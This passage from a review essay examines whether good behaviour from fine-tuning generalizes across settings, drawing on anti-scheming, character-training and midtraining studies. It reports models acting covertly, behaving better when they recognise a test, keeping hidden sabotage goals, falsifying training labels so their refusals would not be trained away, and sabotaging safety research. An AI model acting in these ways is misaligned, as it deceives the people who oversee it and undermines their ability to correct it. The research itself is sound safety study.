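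The effect was small, and the tools may not be its only cause, because the system prompts changed too. Still, it fits Li and colleagues' finding that behaviour spreads more readily between prompts of similar format. The honeypots have tools and long system prompts, so the altered tasks resembled them more closely, even though the right response was still to refuse the same harmful request.

The advice dataset is harder to reconcile with that finding. It consists of plain conversation, like most of the safety training that failed to protect the Claude 4 models when they used tools. Its success suggests that good behaviour spreads more easily across formats when the training examples contain the principle the model will need.

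### OpenAI's training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which applies a related method to scheming. Scheming means pursuing a goal that conflicts with the developer's while hiding it. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), the researchers trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on about 950 artificial situations that gave them an incentive to break rules covertly.

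The researchers first showed the models a written specification against scheming and collected their answers. They kept the answers with good outcomes and good reasoning, then fine-tuned the models on those answers with the specification removed. They then trained the models further with reinforcement learning. As in Anthropic's near-test experiment, the models had to reproduce principled reasoning without the text that had prompted it.

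The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations containing more than 180 environments, which covered sabotage, deliberate underperformance and strategic deception.

| | o4-mini, before → after | o3, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 8.7% → 0.3% | 13.0% → 0.4% |
| Remarks about being tested | 0.9% → 5.5% | 2.3% → 4.5% |

The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both o3 and o4-mini, though o3 still acted covertly in five of the evaluations and o4-mini in four. Learning to give reasons does not guarantee that a model acts on them, since the trained models sometimes cited the specification and broke it anyway, or justified themselves with a rule it did not contain.

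The models remarked more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret. The researchers edited the models' written reasoning to measure the effect. Removing the idea that the model was being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Recognising a test therefore causes better behaviour, and some of the apparent improvement may come from it.

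However, o3 mentions being tested too rarely for this to explain most of its improvement. Even if it would have acted covertly in every additional run in which it mentioned a test, those runs would account for only 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points by which it improved, assuming both rows of the table cover the same runs. The same extreme assumption would account for 4.6 of o4-mini's 8.4 points. Unspoken recognition could account for more of the improvement, as it may have done in Sonnet 4.5. The anti-scheming training may not have caused the extra remarks, since *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports a large increase after reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities.

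Two further experiments show limits to the improvement. The researchers first trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a hypothetical rival model and then applied the anti-scheming training. This suppressed the hidden goal in most contexts, but the model still gave misaligned responses 36% of the time when talking to "trusted allies". In the other experiment, further reinforcement learning for capabilities raised the rate of covert actions from 0.3% to 0.8%. That is still far below the original rate, but the benefit did not persist as well as Anthropic's did under reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

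The study has no comparison group trained on good actions without the reasoning, so it can't show what the reasoning contributed. It is evidence that training on one kind of misconduct, covert rule-breaking, carries over to many new situations that invite the same misconduct.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic wrote the constitution, generated the data with Claude, trained the models and designed most of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies might get different results with other base models and training systems. They ran most of their experiments on small and medium-sized models and can't fully explain why the methods work. They also accept that their audits could miss situations where Claude would take catastrophic action.

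Selection is a further risk, because the researchers compared many versions of their datasets on the same honeypots. Some of the best version's score may come from luck or from a close fit with those tests. That version's good result on the broader assessment makes this less worrying.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models, including Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, sabotage safety research. Outside tests of finished models like these can check Anthropic's claims about a model's behaviour, but checking its claims about the cause would require training the same base model on different datasets.

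Newer tests have also found failures that the original tests do not cover. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehaviour in simulated workplaces by models including Claude Opus 4.5 and later Claude models. Anthropic had applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to all of these Claude models. In one experiment, Claude models had to label whether another model had obeyed its instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. When the prompt warned that Anthropic would use the correct label to train such refusals away, several Claude models usually gave the wrong label.

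Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, so their results don't show how often Claude behaves like this in ordinary use, or that training on ethical reasons caused the behavior. But the models falsified the labels for ethical reasons, and doing so breaks the constitution's rules on honesty and on influencing training. Ethical reasoning can generalize to a new situation and still lead to an action the developer forbids.

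### How narrow the training data was

Good behaviour generalized far beyond the advice dataset, but the dataset is narrow in only some respects. It is small, and in every example a person asks for advice about a dilemma. However, the dilemmas range from copyright disputes to power grids, and the answers draw on many principles in the constitution, whereas the insecure-code dataset shows a single fault in a single kind of task.

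The advice data is also closer to the tests than its form suggests. To generate it, the researchers first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then listed relevant principles from the constitution and built the dilemmas around them. The power grid example concerns how much an automated system should do without human approval, and the blackmail test depends on whether an AI accepts a human decision. The model still had to make a real step from advising on a principle to acting on it, but it did not have to discover the principle.

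The constitution documents are broader still. They run to hundreds of millions of tokens and describe the assistant's whole character, so their effect on blackmail shows how broad training can affect a specific situation it didn't cover. OpenAI's anti-scheming data trains a narrow behaviour, but the evaluations measure that same behaviour. None of these fully matches the case of a model that learns to write insecure code and then gives harmful advice about marriage. The nearest equivalent would be to train a model only on advice about copyright disputes, with no mention of AI or oversight, and then run the blackmail test.

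The contrast between the two Anthropic datasets still matters for spreading good behaviour. A model can fit the near-test examples by learning to recognise a staged temptation and decline it, which changes little about its behaviour elsewhere. The same kind of shortcut limited the spread of compliance in *Safety Offset Learning*. The advice examples concern other people's dilemmas and contain no staged temptation, so to answer them well a model has to learn something about why honesty and oversight matter. It can then use what it learned in situations the data never described.

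## Character training and training on a written specification

Other researchers, like Anthropic with its constitution, have started from a broad description of how a model should behave. In character training, a developer writes down traits and values and trains the model to show them across topics. In a related approach, the developer first trains the model on documents about its specification, then fine-tunes it on examples. Both methods teach far more than one narrow behaviour, so their results can't show that narrow beneficial fine-tuning generalizes broadly by itself. They are better evidence of whether a developer can direct how good behaviour generalizes.

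### Eleven characters in three small models

AI companies use character training but disclose few details of it. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the first open version, which was used to train eleven personas in each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Most of the personas, such as the sarcastic, poetic and remorseful ones, differ mainly in manner, but three have more to do with values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts the flourishing of humanity first, the "loving" persona cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" persona hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

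In the first of the method's three stages, the researchers hand-wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each persona. One line for the humorous persona is "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

The second stage is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model wrote the rejected answers without it. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the loss is

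loss = −ln σ(β · [(ln π(a) − ln π(b)) − (ln π₀(a) − ln π₀(b))]).

Here π is the probability that the current model gives an answer, and π₀ is the same probability before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The loss falls as training raises the probability of a relative to that of b.

In the third stage, the researchers fine-tuned the partly trained model on text it had written about itself, to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out. The model wrote 10,000 answers to ten reflective prompts, such as requests for a Wikipedia-style biography or a letter to an earlier version of itself. It also held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The nonchalant Llama model wrote in its biography that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

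Preference training also makes it fairer to compare good and harmful characters. In the two-answer version of the one-step formula, the expression in square brackets is the change in log-odds since training began. It starts at zero, so every pair has the same initial weight, β/2, whether its preferred answer is good or bad. Maiya and colleagues also added a tenth of the ordinary loss on the preferred answer, which brings back some of the imbalance of ordinary fine-tuning. For a model that behaves well 95% of the time, the imbalance is about 2.6 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

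### How far the characters changed

To measure the change, the researchers gave a model two traits, each a single word such as "pedantic" or "supportive". They told it to adopt one without saying which, then gave it an ordinary user's request. A judge model guessed the chosen trait from the answer. The researchers used 25,000 answers covering about 150 traits to calculate Elo scores for the traits, using the rating system from chess.

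The flourishing and loving versions of Llama both moved away from traits such as arrogance. The flourishing version became more ethical and less sycophantic, while the loving one became more contemplative and gentle. The misaligned version became more argumentative and less remorseful. Training on the loving constitution raised the average correlation between the trait rankings of the three models in the study from 0.44 to 0.87, so their characters became more similar.

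Maiya and colleagues note that the constitutions describe only wanted traits, yet the opposite traits became weaker. They conclude that the models learned the spirit of each constitution as well as its wording. This is only modest evidence of generalization, because a model that learns to be gentle will almost inevitably become less arrogant. In addition, the same model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers and served as the judge. The team acknowledges that using model judges may introduce bias.

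The new characters were fairly hard to override. The researchers told the models, for example, to ignore any role-play and respond as their real selves, then used a classifier to identify the persona from the answer. Models given the persona only through a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Adding a persona direction to the model's activations worked much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Character training worked best on average.

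In a harder test, the original model answered first, and the trained model continued the conversation after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models given only the preference training, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models also trained on the self-written data.

These tests mostly detect a model's writing style. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refuses in one short sentence, and the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions also refuse, each in its own style. The results don't show that a loving model stays kind when unkindness would help it complete a task. The results are also averages over all eleven personas, including the sycophantic and misaligned ones, so the method can make a bad character durable too.

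### Good and harmful characters on the same benchmarks

The researchers gave the flourishing, loving and misaligned models five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and report that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses. In Llama, for example, it reduced the score on the MMLU general-knowledge exam from 67.4% to 53.9%. The misaligned models may have been giving wrong answers because they were trained to, since their constitution calls for plausible but misleading information and many of their training answers were subtly wrong.

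TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, is the most useful of the five for comparing good and bad training. The scores below are percentages.

| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |

All three models started near the middle of the scale, so their scores could rise or fall. The harmful character lowered the score by 8 to 19 points. The good characters did not reliably raise it, and in Qwen they lowered it by about 7 points, well beyond the margin of error. Even the persona described as candid did not become more truthful on this test.

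This apparent asymmetry in favour of harm comes from a comparison that isn't quite even. Training can make a model give wrong answers to questions it could have answered correctly, but a good character can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Qwen's scores may also have moved for reasons unrelated to character, because all three of its personas gained between 7 and 11 points on another benchmark, WinoGrande. A test of honesty about things the models demonstrably know would better measure what they learned from good-character training.

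### The same cheese preferences with two different meanings

A set of good examples usually fits more than one explanation, and the examples alone don't determine which one a model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tried to settle this during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained models on varied synthetic documents that discuss a model specification, including the reasons for it, then fine-tuned them on conversations that demonstrate the specified behaviour.

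Their simplest experiment used conversations in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could come from a liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or just taste. The researchers wrote a specification for each of the first two explanations and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each specification. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations.

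The first copy preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these values less strongly. The cheese data is as narrow as the insecure code, and in this experiment the earlier documents determined which broader value it strengthened.

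Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models as closely as the published materials allowed. They wanted to separate two effects. Documents about pro-American values might make a model more pro-American whatever the later training, or they might change what it learns from the cheese conversations. Only the second would show that documents direct how narrow data spreads. To isolate it, they calculated

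interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is how strongly the model shows the value. A positive result means that the two kinds of training together do more than the sum of their separate effects.

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
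| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Seven of the twelve results are positive with confidence intervals that exclude zero, though Gemma's interval for America barely does. The other five are indistinguishable from zero. Baines and colleagues found strong evidence that the documents shift values by themselves and much weaker evidence that they redirect the cheese training. They had one training run per condition, whereas Li, Wichers and colleagues had four, so some of the inconsistency may be noise. The effect seems real in some models, but a developer couldn't assume it would appear in a new one.

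### From conversations to agentic tests

The same method had much larger effects on the agentic misalignment evaluation. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also uses Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

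The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges in which the assistant follows the specification, with no tools and no emails to discover. The baseline in the table was trained on these examples, including written reasoning, but not on the documents. It resembles the first stage of OpenAI's anti-scheming training. The table shows the percentages of misaligned behaviour that Li, Wichers and colleagues reported, followed by those that Baines and colleagues measured on the released models.

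| Training | Qwen2.5-32B, reported | Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | Qwen3-32B, reported | Qwen3-32B, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68 | 67 | 54 | 51 |
| Examples with reasoning | 48 | 48 | 14 | 14 |
| Documents, then examples | 5 | 3 | 7 | 11 |

The result for Qwen2.5 is large and held up when it was measured again. For Qwen3, the examples alone produced most of the reduction, and the documents removed only another three points when Baines and colleagues measured them. In a comment on the forum version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explains that these models had received assistant training before they were trained on the documents, unlike the base models in the cheese experiment. The specification could therefore change an existing assistant, which is what most developers would need.

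The documents also reduced the number of examples a model needed. Li, Wichers and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to match a given misalignment rate if it had trained on the documents first. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer examples without reasoning and about 10 times fewer with it. These ratios don't count the documents, so the total training text did not fall nearly as much. With enough reasoning examples, Qwen3 reached almost zero misalignment even without the documents.

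The good behaviour carried over from plain conversation to tool use, which is a real change of setting. But the researchers wrote the specification to address the same motives that the test provokes, so the model did not have to infer the principle on its own. The same was true of Anthropic's advice data.

### Rules, subrules and explanations

Training on the documents teaches the model a specification's content, so researchers can use the method to compare specifications. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote three specifications with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, one added the values and reasons behind each rule, and one divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third were the same length, and the researchers produced the same amount of training text from each of the three.

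Both longer versions produced less misalignment than the bare rules. Explanations had the clearest advantage over subrules on "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify a harmful action.

| Specification | Policy misuse in Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse in Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and explanations | 2% | 0% |

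This comparison avoids a weakness in Anthropic's experiments on reasons, where the better answers also differed more from the model's usual writing. Here, explanations and subrules had equal space and went through the same process. A rule alone leaves room for dispute about what it covers, and training the model on the rule's purpose as well leaves less. The evidence is limited to five rules, two related models and a single family of tests.

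Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) reports using these methods on a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained it on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, then on single exchanges in which it gives advice on difficult problems. They tested it in settings unlike the training, such as long conversations with a simulated user who has delusions, and tasks that reward breaking a constraint. Training on the exchanges improved results on every safety test. Training on the documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the effect of the exchanges.

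The team spent weeks working on the documents without good results and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation.

The same researchers also saw good behaviour spread too far. They wrote examples in which the assistant asks for clarification when a request is unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" Google DeepMind suggests that if a dataset contains too many examples of the form "if X, then do Y", the model learns always to do Y. This is the same preference for the simpler, general solution that Soligo and colleagues found in harmful training. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped with such problems.

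### Stories about good and bad AIs in pretraining

A developer could also change the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave either well or badly.

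The test had 4,174 questions about situations such as designing a successor model. Each offered one aligned action and one misaligned action that would help an AI keep or gain power. The researchers based the synthetic documents on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and wrote none for the 1,503 drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any assistant training.

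| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Here the good data had far more effect than the bad. On the article questions, the good stories lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, which is 80% of the possible improvement. The bad stories raised it from 45% to 51%, or 11% of the possible increase. This is one of the more evenly matched comparisons of good and bad training, because both sets of documents covered the same situations in similar numbers and the starting rate was near the middle of the scale.

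One likely reason for the difference is that ordinary web text already contains many stories of dangerous AIs, so a few more would add little. The improvement from removing AI discussion supports this. The good stories also explain why the AI rejected the bad option, which makes them richer than plain examples of good conduct, but the bad stories had explanations too.

The test favours the method in some ways. Each article question had about 2,800 good documents about similar situations, so those questions are close to the training data. The textbook questions are a better check, and the improvement on them was just as large. But they use the same two-option format and deal with the same broad risks, so a model could do well by learning that the AI in such questions picks the responsible-sounding answer.

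Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good stories. The model with bad stories also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. The researchers can't fully explain this, but they suggest that a bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned it clearly. The later safety data also dealt mostly with dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking, so it had less influence than the stories on this test.

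Developers may be able to get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Models that saw about 500 million tokens of good stories at the end of pretraining made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after all later training, compared with 13.2% for models that saw about ten times as much of this text throughout pretraining. Average scores on seven tests of ability fell by two to four points. The good stories did not protect the models against emergent misalignment from later harmful fine-tuning, though the reinforcement learning by Jagadeesh and colleagues may have given some such protection.

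### The same stories in a reasoning model

The improvement was smaller in a model closer to a commercial one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) started with a model about the size of o4-mini that had finished ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, trained another on the same number of bad ones, and gave a third neither. All three copies then learned to reason through mathematics and coding tasks, without any safety training.

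On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. In tests based on conversations, the models trained on good and bad documents usually scored similarly, and both scored at least as high as the model with no documents. The model trained on good documents did better on a blackmail scenario, but the one trained on bad documents did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In tests with tools, the average scores of all three models were indistinguishable.

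OpenAI suggests that any discussion of AI alignment may make the subject more prominent in the model, whether the stories end well or badly. That would explain why bad documents sometimes helped. This result fits poorly with the idea that a model copies the AI characters it has read about, at least after long training on reasoning. The researchers call the results preliminary and note that they tested only one kind of document. Unlike Li, Wichers and colleagues, they also didn't follow the documents with conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

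### Rules that no example demonstrates

A written description would be most valuable if it could produce good behaviour that no training example shows. Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. A charter tells the clerk how to choose, for instance by picking the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. It never mentions cost. The models trained on documents about the charter, then on examples that depended on five of its seven clauses.

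The models applied the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, and so did models that had never seen the documents. On the other two clauses, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion weights) and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. Some of this gain came from documents that showed clerks applying those two clauses. When the researchers replaced these documents with general descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models.

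A second experiment used a fictional programming language called Python 4. GLM-4.5-Air learned the language's rules from documents and was then fine-tuned on good examples that used only four of them. Its use of four other rules fell from 75% to 50% on questions designed to call for them, and the drop was even larger in smaller models. The model may have learned that correct programs don't need the rules missing from the examples.

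The documents' influence was also easy to override. Baines and colleagues gave GLM-4.5-Air 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so only the documents indicated which to follow. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the lowest price cut this to 13%. Only those 164 examples separated the two motives, which may explain their large effect.

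Invented rules are a hard test, because no character in the pretraining text follows them. A model has much stronger associations to draw on for honesty and respect for human decisions. But the weakness also appeared with the specification about self-preservation. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the fine-tuning answers for Qwen2.5, its misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31%, well below the 65% for a model without the documents. With 20% of the answers reversed, the rate was 67%, about the same as without the documents. Qwen3 was more resistant and returned to its rate without the documents only when 80% of the answers were reversed.

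In the shipping experiment, one version of the model followed the charter 90% of the time and another followed it 13% of the time, but both knew the charter's clauses about equally well and endorsed it about equally often in conversation. Asking the model about its values would not have revealed this change.

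## Whether broad spread supports the claim that safety reaches untrained situations

Developers want models to behave well in situations that training didn't cover. This looks achievable if the effects of good examples spread broadly, but a model can improve on average in new situations and still be unsafe in some of them.

### The argument from general concepts

Anthropic can't list and train on every situation in which Claude might do harm, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge. The argument for relying on spread is that a model learns concepts such as honesty in pretraining, and these concepts apply to far more situations than any text describes. If fine-tuning makes the assistant more honest in general, the assistant should also be more honest in situations the developer left out of training. The developer would then need only enough examples to pick out the right concept.

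Emergent misalignment supports the middle step because it shows that training on code can change something general enough to affect advice about marriage. For good behaviour, the best support comes from Anthropic's advice data. Training on this data nearly eliminated misconduct in tests with tools, even though it consisted only of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues expected documents about the constitution to have a similar effect. They reasoned that once a model has a detailed picture of Claude's character, fine-tuning it on some of Claude's traits should bring out the rest.

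Kutasov and colleagues, who include Jan Leike, Amanda Askell and Chris Olah, are encouraged that these techniques will keep working as Anthropic scales them up, and hope that other companies can use them. But they also write that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple is more optimistic. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he says his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe has fallen from over 70% in 2022 to under 5%. That estimate depends on much more than how training generalizes, so by itself it is weak evidence that safety reaches untrained situations.

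The argument gives a good reason to expect a model's behaviour to improve in untrained situations. Calling a model safe in those situations is usually a stronger claim, that it will almost never do serious harm. Most of the disagreement is about whether showing the first comes close to showing the second.

### Later training can reverse the gain

If a few thousand examples can shift a model's general disposition, a few thousand others can shift it back, so the ease with which good behaviour spreads is also a reason to doubt that it will last. In the one-step formula, good and bad examples affect unseen prompts through the same connection, and the bad ones get more weight on a well-behaved model.

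This can happen without anyone intending it. In the 80,000 Hours transcript *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans gives two examples from Anthropic. The company trains helpful-only models for internal use, to measure what its models could do without safeguards. Some of these had mildly malicious tendencies of their own, which the people using them had not noticed. The other example is the model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. When researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work.

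The best reply is that developers control their own training and can make good behaviour more durable. Anthropic's improvements survived reinforcement learning, although that training itself rewarded harmlessness. The OpenAI model trained in twelve domains lost much less from bad medical advice than its comparison model. However, Kutasov and colleagues warn that companies are rapidly adding new kinds of tasks to build capabilities, so safety data that was once sufficient may no longer be enough.

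A company that tests its model after every stage of training can probably manage this problem. It is much harder to manage for open models, because anyone can fine-tune them after release and the developer can't check the result.

### A concept close to the intended one

Training can also strengthen a general concept that differs from the one the developer intended. Evans doubts that pretraining text contains the right concept. He argues that an AI should not imitate any historical figure exactly. An AI has to understand that it is an AI and help strangers with all kinds of mundane tasks, such as clerical work, which moral heroes did not spend their time doing. Anthropic's constitution takes about 100 pages, by his count, to describe the behaviour the company wants. Human writing does contain many bad characters, and a model that adopted almost any of them would be a failure.

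His team found by accident that training a model on one concept can also bring out many behaviors associated with it. They fine-tuned models to answer questions about birds using names that were common in the 19th century but have since fallen out of use. Some of the models then behaved as if they were living in that century. They named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and sometimes expressed outdated views about gender. The team is still trying to find out why this happens in only some models. Someone who only wanted old-fashioned vocabulary could easily have missed the change in views.

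The same could happen with good examples. Patient, deferential answers might fit either a considerate character or a servile one, just as the cheese preferences fitted two different values.

Anthropic ran into a related problem with its preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues used it to choose training examples from the scenarios that resembled their blackmail and sabotage tests. This worked even worse than keeping the answers in which the assistant resisted temptation. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging appropriate behaviour in such scenarios, which would mean that its learned standard of a good answer did not extend to them.

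A developer can try to supply the missing concept, for example with documents about a constitution or stories about well-behaved AIs. This is a good reply to Evans's point about archetypes, since a model can learn a character that human writing lacks. But concepts supplied this way may be weaker than ones that appear throughout pretraining. In experiments by Baines and colleagues, a small share of contrary examples overrode much of what the documents had taught.

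Dalrymple says that "Every rogue AI is rogue in its own way", echoing Tolstoy's line about unhappy families. If good AIs are all alike, as Tolstoy's happy families are, many different sets of good examples should produce roughly the same character, and small errors in the data would matter less. Evans also thinks there are many ways to be bad, but he concludes that the intended character is a small target and so easy to miss. If good characters converge, models trained on different good datasets should agree in difficult cases that none of the data covers, whereas on Evans's view they should agree only on ordinary requests.

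### How reliable good behaviour has to be

In his interview with Qureshi, recorded on 30 June and 1 July 2026, Evans says he expects emergent alignment and emergent misalignment to be "quite symmetric" at a high level, though good behaviour might not spread in every model.

Evans sees a practical asymmetry. A model that tries to sabotage its user's research 5% of the time is enough to demonstrate emergent misalignment, but a developer relying on emergent alignment could not accept that model, even if it behaved well the other 95% of the time. He still considers emergent alignment a promising subject for research, but he expects companies to continue to need a complex training process.

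Over a billion uses, the 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour in his example comes to a million failures. To rule out a rate this high by testing, suppose that a model fails with probability p in each use and that researchers run n independent tests drawn at random from real use. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 3/n. The table shows which values of p different numbers of tests can rule out if the model passes all of them.

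| Tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 2,000 | 1 in 667 | 1.5 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. About 3,000 clean tests are feasible, because a model can answer them automatically. Three million are much harder if each is a long task that someone has to check. How serious the failure is also matters, since a million slightly rude answers would do less damage than a few acts of sabotage.

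The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, and conditional misalignment can make that assumption false. Evans's team mixed the biographical facts about Hitler into ordinary training data, making them 3% of the examples and formatting them slightly differently. The model adopted the Hitler persona when a question had the same formatting and otherwise behaved normally, so tests in ordinary formatting would not have revealed the persona, however many were run.

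Suppose a condition occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and makes the model misbehave 20% of the time. The overall failure rate is 2 in 100,000, which gives 20,000 failures in a billion conversations. Researchers who sample conversations at random need about 150,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they know the condition and include it in every test, 14 tests are enough.

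Deliberate searching can therefore find far more than random sampling. Evans recommends testing in a very wide range of contexts. He thinks that if the misalignment arose by accident, behaviour might be slightly worse in some of these contexts, which researchers could then investigate. This is a reasonable reply to the objection, but it works only if the misalignment also affects behaviour outside its exact trigger.

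Methods that examine a model's internal activity might help find bad personas and the triggers that activate them. Evans and his colleagues developed "activation oracles", language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. Evans has some hope that an oracle could detect a bad persona once a trigger has activated it. He is less hopeful about finding a dormant trigger, because the model's activity may contain little sign of the trigger until it appears. The oracles' descriptions are also sometimes made up.

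Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe misalignment limited to certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and adds that the company's other protections would probably prevent a catastrophe. It lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Broad good training plausibly helps most with misalignment across all contexts, so a company that relies on it still needs protections, such as monitoring, against misalignment that appears only in certain contexts.

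### From conversations to long autonomous tasks

Most of the experiments on broad spread use single questions and answers, so their failure rates can't simply be carried over to long tasks. An agent working alone for hours faces many more decisions. If it makes 1,000 decisions with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of serious misbehaviour at each, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real decisions are not independent, however. A model with a stable good character might do better than this, while one that makes an early bad decision might make more that follow from it.

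Good behaviour learned in conversations sometimes carries over to situations where a model acts on its own. This happened with Anthropic's advice data but not with the earlier safety training of the Claude 4 models, so developers have to test for it in each case.

Safety results can differ between standard tests and agentic work, as they did for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. According to its system card, the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's standard tests of harmful requests and user well-being. But when it wrote code or operated a computer as an agent, without the released product's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared. It also helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate, so one plausible explanation is a general shift towards helping.

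Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the same model got the company's highest scores to date on another test, an automated audit of its behaviour in simulated situations. The company also says that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it has been given. According to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios, and the model did better than other recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

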